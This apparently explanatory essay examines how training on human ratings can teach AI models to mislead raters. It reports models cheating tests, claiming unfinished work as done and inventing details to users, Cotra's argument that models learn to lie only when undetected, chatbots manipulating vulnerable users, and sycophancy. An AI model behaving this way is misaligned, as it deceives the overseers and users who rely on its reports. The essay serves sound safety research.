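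Training makes the difference larger. Suppose the model learns in each round to produce answers in the proportions in which raters approved them. With random errors, raters approve any right answer nine times as often as any wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. Now suppose the errors are systematic. Before training, a tenth of the wrong answers share a flaw that no rater notices. Raters approve all of these and reject every other wrong answer, so they still miss 10% of wrong answers, as in the random case.

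| Rounds of training | Right (random errors) | Approved (random errors) | Right (systematic errors) | Approved (systematic errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 22% | 16% | 98% |
| 2 | 62% | 60% | 14% | 99% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 13% | 99% |

With random errors, the model is nearly always right after three rounds, even though most answers in its first batch of training data were wrong. With systematic errors, the first round removes every mistake raters can see. After that, the remaining flawed answers slowly replace the right ones, because raters still reject a tenth of the right answers and none of the flawed ones. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would prefer the second model at every stage.

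Real training doesn't copy approved answers this exactly, and real raters make both kinds of mistake. But the example shows why a false positive rate measured before training is so uninformative. It also fits Wong and colleagues' results, in which a monitor's random errors seemed to do less damage.

### Why errors in AI work may be harder to spot

Some kinds of work are more prone to systematic errors than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, from *fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, which don't. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to write down the rule. A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically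 flawed.

AI companies hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, focus on agents that would help estimate the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the next model.

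People have made such bad judgements without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have revealed the mistake. Later experiments did, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

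They also argue that reviewers will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss (see the table above). Human researchers also write for reviewers and learn what gets past them, so the difference is one of degree. But a researcher might learn from a few dozen reviews in a career, while a model can learn from many thousands of ratings.

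AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, though the mistake is obvious to anyone who looks at the file name. A subtler version is more worrying. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so a model might also be able to tell from a test's wording that it is being tested, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect the wording.

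Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Eventually, some of the agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

Even if every result is sound, people may combine them badly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer could check each paper thoroughly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when agents do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its assumptions. They doubt that existing methods for helping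 raters can handle evidence connected in this way.

This argument is about what is likely to happen, and the paper includes no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. To show that models do make such errors, they cite system cards, the reports that developers publish on their new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviors, so they don't show which model is more honest.

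An impossible task is the extreme case of the approval calculation, because every approved answer is wrong. It is also easy for the developer to judge, because they know in advance that any claim of success is false. When a task is only very hard, the rater can't rule out success in advance, and a false claim of success looks much like a true one.

### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI models often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He bases this on his own experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and on what other users told him. He often gave the models large tasks that were hard to check and let them work alone for long periods. He says this probably made the problems more common and more visible than in typical use.

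In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits for a slow operation. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

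In another case, he had models build a set of questions that each required several reasoning steps. In the first version, the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

A rater could have caught either error with one direct question, so these cases are much easier than Cotra's contracts. But a rater has to think to ask, and many don't have time to question every piece of work that looks complete. Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They usually assessed simple cases reasonably well, but a confident write-up sometimes led them to judge failed work successful, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

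He suspects that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and he doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging their work. More broadly, it seems to him that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself. That would match the right-hand columns of the table, where approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy. But he didn't measure either quantity, and one person's experience can't show how common the problem is.

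Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. Both forecasts concern tasks about as hard to check as his own and equally close to the limit of what the models can do. He expected developers to fix the errors that people can see, but thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it.

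### How laboratory staff and users replied

An employee of an AI laboratory replied at length in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The employee had sometimes called current models "pretty aligned". They already knew that the problems described in the post occurred, but after reading it they thought the problems were more common than they had believed.

The employee's main objection was that models could have turned out worse. A few years earlier, many people thought it plausible that models this capable would scheme against their developers, seek power or strategically cover up their mistakes. The employee thought that current models instead had crude habits of misrepresenting their work, and that these habits were easier to detect and mostly made the models less useful. The employee still didn't think current models were aligned enough to automate alignment research,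 and was quite worried that developers would fail to make them good at tasks that are difficult to evaluate.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but was less sure that people would notice if a model occasionally covered up its mistakes. Another commenter cited an incident from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, in which a user asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, why a subtask was taking so long. The model had never started the subtask, but it invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. The employee replied that the examples in that part of the system card came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one. The incident still gives raters a reason to be wary of relying on direct questions.

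There is little evidence on whether the problems described in the post have improved since. Greenblatt already found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its tasks, though he also saw much more brazen cheating from it, perhaps because he had started giving it harder work. Going only by Anthropic's public reports, he guessed that Mythos Preview was somewhat, but not hugely, better behaved. It still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate he considered similar to that of earlier models. The 45% figure for Opus 4.7 isn't comparable because that test didn't include such an instruction. One user wrote in the discussion that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at completing whole tasks. Another complained that Opus 4.6 introduced errors several times a week and then claimed that they had been there before.

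### What people could still judge

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly. Some records were so long that reviewers benefited from an AI assistant, but he attributed this to the amount of work, not to any step that people couldn't follow. When a person can check the record and see whether something is wrong, developers can correct the problem and test again. Hubinger expected this to fail with systems smarter than their overseers, because the systems' actions may be too complex to understand and their faults too subtle to catch.

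This is compatible with most of what Greenblatt reported. A careful reader of the code would have seen that the program had not been converted. But Hubinger was mainly concerned with whether people can tell that a model is misbehaving, and raters often also have to judge whether its work is good. A reviewer might follow every step an agent took in a research project, find nothing dishonest and still not know whether its conclusion was right.

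It also matters how closely people look. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has human evaluators compare AI models' freelance work with a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the center, describes a bathroom design project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of the room but had been made with an image generator. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator would see this at once on opening the 3D file, but might rate the work highly after looking only at the picture.

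Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested what careful human graders can find in the work of the newest models. It took tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks involving judgement. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

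One of GPT-6 Astra's errors resembles the problem with the contracts because all the facts were available but hard to interpret. The model was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised that the finding came from a flaw in the setup. A rater who knew less about such experiments might have taken it for a discovery and rewarded it.

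Epoch's next round, in November, showed that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including these two, met Epoch's employee standard. In October, Hong and colleagues had suggested that one reason for such gaps is that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

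These results support Hubinger's view that people can still judge what models produce, even a year later and with much stronger models. But the conditions were favourable, because the graders were judging the kind of work their own organisation does every day and knew what a good result looked like. Hong and colleagues note that grading by hand takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and a training run needs far more ratings than an evaluation of six models. Grading by hand also can't measure the graders' own systematic errors, so although a score of 65% shows that they found many faults, we can't tell from it how many they missed.

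The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both pieces of work and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary. Developers therefore may not be able to save the expense of human grading by using AI models instead.

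## Whether ratings teach models to mislead raters

If raters keep missing the same flaw, training makes it more common, even if the model knows nothing about the raters. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022), Cotra argued that a sufficiently capable model would also learn what its raters get wrong and knowingly mislead them.

She illustrated this with an invented company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Alex learns from human feedback and automatic scores on many kinds of task. For the sake of argument, Cotra assumed that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this training is enough to automate research, and that the company takes only the most obvious precautions. On those assumptions, she thought AI systems were more likely than not to take over from humanity eventually. Her claims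 about ratings come earlier in the argument and don't depend on that conclusion.

### From mistakes to deception

Cotra starts with raters' systematic errors. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun would have received higher ratings for hiding it. She thought it would be very surprising if the people training models today had no similar mistaken beliefs. Raters also misjudge harm. People like quick fixes such as subprime loans, spend too little on preventing rare disasters, and are slow to notice harm spread thinly over many people. A model running a supply chain could therefore please its raters by improving everyday efficiency while neglecting preparation for rare shortages.

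A capable model could predict these errors. Alex was trained on a wide range of writing about machine learning, and it can learn from its ratings what raters look for and what they don't understand. Cotra compared Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. She called this kind of knowledge *situational awareness*.

Training would then reward the model for using what it knows. Cotra called the resulting strategy *playing the training game*. The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that earns more reward. Most of her examples are mild, such as telling white lies or putting more effort into the parts of a job that raters can easily measure. Employees, advertisers and politicians do this all the time, and she didn't think it would be catastrophic by itself. She worried about how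 a model with this strategy would behave once people had less control over it. She reasoned that honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training never includes a case where the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more.

Developers will catch some of the deception and penalise it, which may teach the model either honesty or only caution. Suppose a lie would earn the model 1 extra point in each of 100 training situations. Developers later discover the lie in 90 of them and change the 1 point to −5.

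| Strategy | 90 situations where developers discover lies | 10 situations where they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lie | −450 | +10 | −440 |
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie only when developers won't find out | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The penalties make constant lying a bad strategy, but the cautious model is never penalised, because it behaves exactly like the honest one in the 90 situations where developers can discover a lie. Cotra therefore expected penalties for discovered misconduct to "select for patience". In the essay's *Appendices*, she adds that the model would try to maximise its final reward, after all corrections.

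The cautious strategy works only if the model can predict which lies developers will discover. If it can't, it loses an average of 4.4 points per lie and scores highest by being honest. Cundy and Gleave's experiment with a lie detector produced both honesty and evasion of the detector.

Cotra considered several simple fixes and expected them to change how a model misleads raters but not to stop it. A company could have well-informed people judge how the model treats less informed ones. For example, sixth graders could judge its conversations with third graders, ninth graders could judge its conversations with sixth graders, and so on. But the series has to stop at the best raters the company can hire, and the model could behave as if those people were always judging. Raters with different politics might leave the model unsure whom to please, but it could still look for clues about who was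 rating, and flattery works on most people. If the company required a justification for every action, the model could learn which arguments persuade raters.

### Habits and goals

A model that plays the training game pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed that reinforcement learning would normally produce such a model. He calls an agent that earns reward for eating pizza a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one. He argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward in this way, because reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computation led to it. The result could be a taste for pizza, or just a habit of going where the pizza used to be. A chatbot that gets high ratings for confident answers might likewise develop a habit of sounding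 confident, without having any aim that involves its raters.

Turner later said the essay was about methods that adjust a model directly from the rewards its attempts receive, such as PPO, a common choice for RLHF. The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong.

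A habit can mislead raters too, as the simulated robot hand's did, so training could produce misleading behaviour even if Turner's argument is right. The argument matters more for what happens when developers try to correct that behaviour. A model with a fixed habit of exaggerating will also exaggerate to people who can catch it, and they can train the habit away, but a model that pursues reward may stop exaggerating to those people and continue with everyone else.

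Cotra had partly allowed for this reply. By "incentivized" she meant only that training would reward the training game more than the alternatives. She treated whether training would find that strategy as a separate question, though she believed it would. A stronger argument that Alex would carry habits rather than goals into new situations could change her mind. She also thought a model with some other long-term goal would still try to earn a high reward, because doing so would make future models more likely to resemble it.

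Others suggested to Cotra that honesty might be easier to learn, since a liar has to keep what it believes separate from what it tells people. She thought this could be decisive if honesty earned almost as much as the training game, but she expected it to earn significantly less. In the table above, the cautious liar is only 10 points ahead, so a model might learn honesty even if it is only slightly easier. If developers discovered only 30 of the 100 lies, the cautious liar would be 70 points ahead. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many profitable lies raters miss, which will differ between tasks.

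Another objection compares the model to a child. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults easily catch them, and most don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubted that an early aversion to deception would survive if deception kept earning significantly more reward than honesty. She also pointed out that a model would have been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its training on feedback began, so it wouldn't be much like an impressionable child.

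She didn't expect experiments on 2022 models to change her views much, because those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. Later researchers have tested a narrower claim, that training on ratings makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. That claim could be true whether the model learns habits or goals.

### A test with human evaluators

The best-known test is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks have *gold labels*, the best available verdicts on whether an output is right. For the questions, three to five people determined the right answer without a time limit. A program counted as right if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

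The researchers then had people judge answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems from the models before and after RLHF. For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At 250 words a minute, they could read only about 750 words in that time, so they had to search for the relevant part. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code on test cases they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

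| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness in any of them. In the first, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from comparing different problems.

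Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions. For the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every case, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. The result for programs is less certain, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

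The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, evaluators sometimes found this evidence nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending one option and end up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

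After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the ordinary rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the deception.

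However, the reward for programs didn't come from human ratings. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule agreed with evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). Because it approximates how a hurried rater checks programs, it shows what training on such a rater's habits might do.

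### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran this experiment's training on questions. The model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published pre-RLHF model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the model received it. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, but judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve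 little except how good the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three versions, the one with questions and a general reward model, and gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

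To isolate the effect of the missing text, they restored the cuts and hid the story from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the full story made a large difference. But the reward hacking from their rerun of the original setup, where reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have helped prevent it, although their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. This conclusion also depends on what counts as reward hacking. With the cuts restored, reward still rose while accuracy barely improved, which is close to the pattern Wen and colleagues warned about.

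The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic. They said that popular training software commonly shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full texts, even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent raters with too little time to check a long source. Judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the stories either. They regarded intention as a matter of degree and stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

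Chandna and colleagues replied that the judges in those debates had other help, such as the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment. They also objected that the paper never mentions the missing text. One table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the question-answering model's inputs, even though that model was given part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out what had happened.

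The defence is stronger for hard tasks than for ordinary ones. A reward model without the story is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who can't judge Cotra's financial contracts at all, but not for the evaluators in the same study, who had the passage and three minutes to search it. The model being trained also usually couldn't have known the right answer, whereas Cotra was worried about a model that knows the truth and gets more reward for hiding it.

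None of this changes the finding that human evaluators, with the passage in front of them, approved more wrong answers after training than before. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study, and argue only that a model would probably have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. They cast doubt on the claim that standard RLHF has this effect when the reward model can see the source. Their single rerun, which took eight high-end processors about three days, suggests that training can then improve accuracy substantially. They accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

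### Why users are easier to exploit than paid raters

A paid rater usually judges answers to other people's questions, so the model knows little or nothing about that rater. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has just told the model about their problems and opinions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model can learn from this second kind of rating. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.)

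Language models played the users, and the researchers repeatedly trained a chatbot on their thumbs up and thumbs down. The starting model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- As a booking assistant, it told users it had made a booking when the booking tool had returned an error they couldn't see.
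- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

These simulated users all gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users prefer good advice. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. The vulnerable users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't reveal this.

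A chatbot can get higher ratings by targeting vulnerable users. Suppose that these users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and everyone else does the opposite. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, and encouraging everyone gets −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give each the response it prefers and average 1. The gain over good advice is only 0.04, so a developer watching average satisfaction might not notice it.

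If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, it has to treat everyone the same way. Encouragement then improves its overall ratings only if more than half of the raters prefer it. This is why Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to exploit. The model can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters, rather than one person's. Paid raters lose some of this advantage if they talk with the model before rating it, since they may reveal a good deal about themselves.

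Common weaknesses can still be serious. Users of the booking assistant couldn't see the error, so even careful ones would have rewarded the lie. Paid raters would have the same problem unless they could see more than the users did.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data, which had little effect in the therapy setting even when safety data made up to 75% of the total. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given a developer false confidence. Even without it, a chatbot that targeted only 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

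In the second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This resembles the last step in Cotra's argument, in which correcting the misconduct that developers recognise leaves a subtler kind in place. But the chatbot need not have understood the filter, because removing the obvious lies left subtler attempts among the examples that still earned a thumbs up.

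Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by having a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and it rarely stated openly harmful motives. The chatbot hadn't written out any reasoning during training, so the rewards had affected its reasoning indirectly. Written reasoning isn't always faithful, but this looks more like a rationalized habit than a plan to collect thumbs up. The habit was still selective, which weakens the reassuring side of Turner's argument, because it shows that training can produce a habit that appears only with the people who reward it.

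The researchers saw similar harm when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially from the users who were unsure about harmful behaviour. The best evidence on how often real users would reward such behaviour comes from companies that train on their users' ratings.

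### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) links the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. The company called this an early assessment and published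 no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. It chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. A developer that trains on users' ratings and then uses their approval to check the result is likely to miss errors in those ratings.

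Flattery was a known problem well before this update. Research cited by Williams and colleagues had found that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and there was some evidence that RLHF contributes to this. It remained unclear how much of the tendency comes from RLHF and how much from the text that models first learn from.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, which is somewhat reassuring. Flattery of millions of users is hard to miss, even if every test before release looks good. It is easier to miss a model that misleads only 2% of its users, or one whose mistakes users can't recognise.

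OpenAI promised to block future releases over behavioural problems even when tests with users look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction resembles hindsight rating, and both help only when people eventually discover that the advice was bad.

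### A model trained to exploit known errors

Cotra's argument is about a model that knows how it was trained, which the flattering version of GPT-4o didn't need to know. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers built such a model to study. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained it on invented documents about the errors of reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited some errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

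This supports one step in Cotra's argument, that a model can use what it has read about its evaluators' mistakes. It isn't evidence that ordinary training on ratings leads to this behaviour, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit the errors. They mainly wanted to find out whether other people could discover the model's objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told its objective succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

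Methods that detect deliberately trained behaviour may work less well on behaviour that nobody intended. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model after RLHF.

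## Rejecting what raters do not understand, and training on results instead

If neither a rater nor a detector can find what is wrong with an answer, a developer can still have raters mark down everything they don't understand. The model would then earn no reward for Cotra's fraudulent contracts, however well it disguised them, but it would also earn none for honest contracts that were too complicated for the rater.

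Suppose a model makes 40 proposals that its raters can't follow. Thirty of them are good and ten are harmful. If a good proposal is worth $g$ and a harmful one costs $h$, approving all 40 is worth

$$30g - 10h$$

and rejecting all 40 is worth nothing. Rejecting them pays only if $h > 3g$, that is, if one harm costs more than three times what one good proposal is worth. If a harm costs only as much as a good proposal gains, the rule throws away $20g$. If a harmful proposal could ruin the company, at a cost of $100g$, approving everything loses $970g$ and the rule is clearly right.

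When a share $s$ of the proposals is harmful, the break-even ratio of $h$ to $g$ is $(1-s)/s$. It is 19 if 5% are harmful and 1 if half are. Raters can't estimate $s$ by reading proposals they don't understand, and training can change $s$. If raters approved whatever they couldn't follow, training would reward the model for being hard to follow, and raters might approve an obscurely written harmful plan that they would reject in plain language. A developer who found 10 harmful proposals in 40 before training might find 20 in 40 afterwards, which would lower the break-even ratio from 3 to 1.

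The developer could also pay for a reliable check of each proposal, at a cost of $c$ per check. Checking all 40 keeps only the good ones and is worth $30g - 40c$. At $h = 3g$, approving everything and rejecting everything are both worth nothing, so checking is worthwhile if each check costs less than $0.75g$. At $h = g$, approving everything is worth $20g$, so each check has to cost less than $0.25g$.

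### The price of staying checkable

When raters apply the rule in training, they give the model an incentive to change what it proposes. The developer loses less than $30g$ if the model can recast some of its good proposals in a form that raters can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this loss in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

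In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Training on results can therefore make a model harder to oversee even when the results are what its designers want.

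Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, called the prover, to convince a verifier whose initial training took about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, so that old tricks stopped working.

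Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover was never trained on human judgements. By the end, they could judge its work as well as they had judged the original model's. But the prover improved only half as much as a model trained on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the loss as 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

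The method also needed a verifier of a suitable size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can simply be too weak to check some work. If so, a human rater may also be unable to check some work.

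They also suspected that their experiment overstated the tax, because a single text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two by training one small model to get the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solution for a weaker verifier without changing the answer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
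| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same, with a translator | 56.9% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared. However, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The model in the last row also had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

Both experiments relied on known answers during training, so they don't show how much performance a model would lose if its work on Cotra's contracts had to be checkable. A translator would also add a risk, since its tidy account of a contract could leave out an important clause.

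### Why a cautious developer might lose

Cotra's second worry was that the less valuable models this rule produces "may be outcompeted by models trained with outcome metrics like profit". This could happen even when rejecting the proposals is the right decision.

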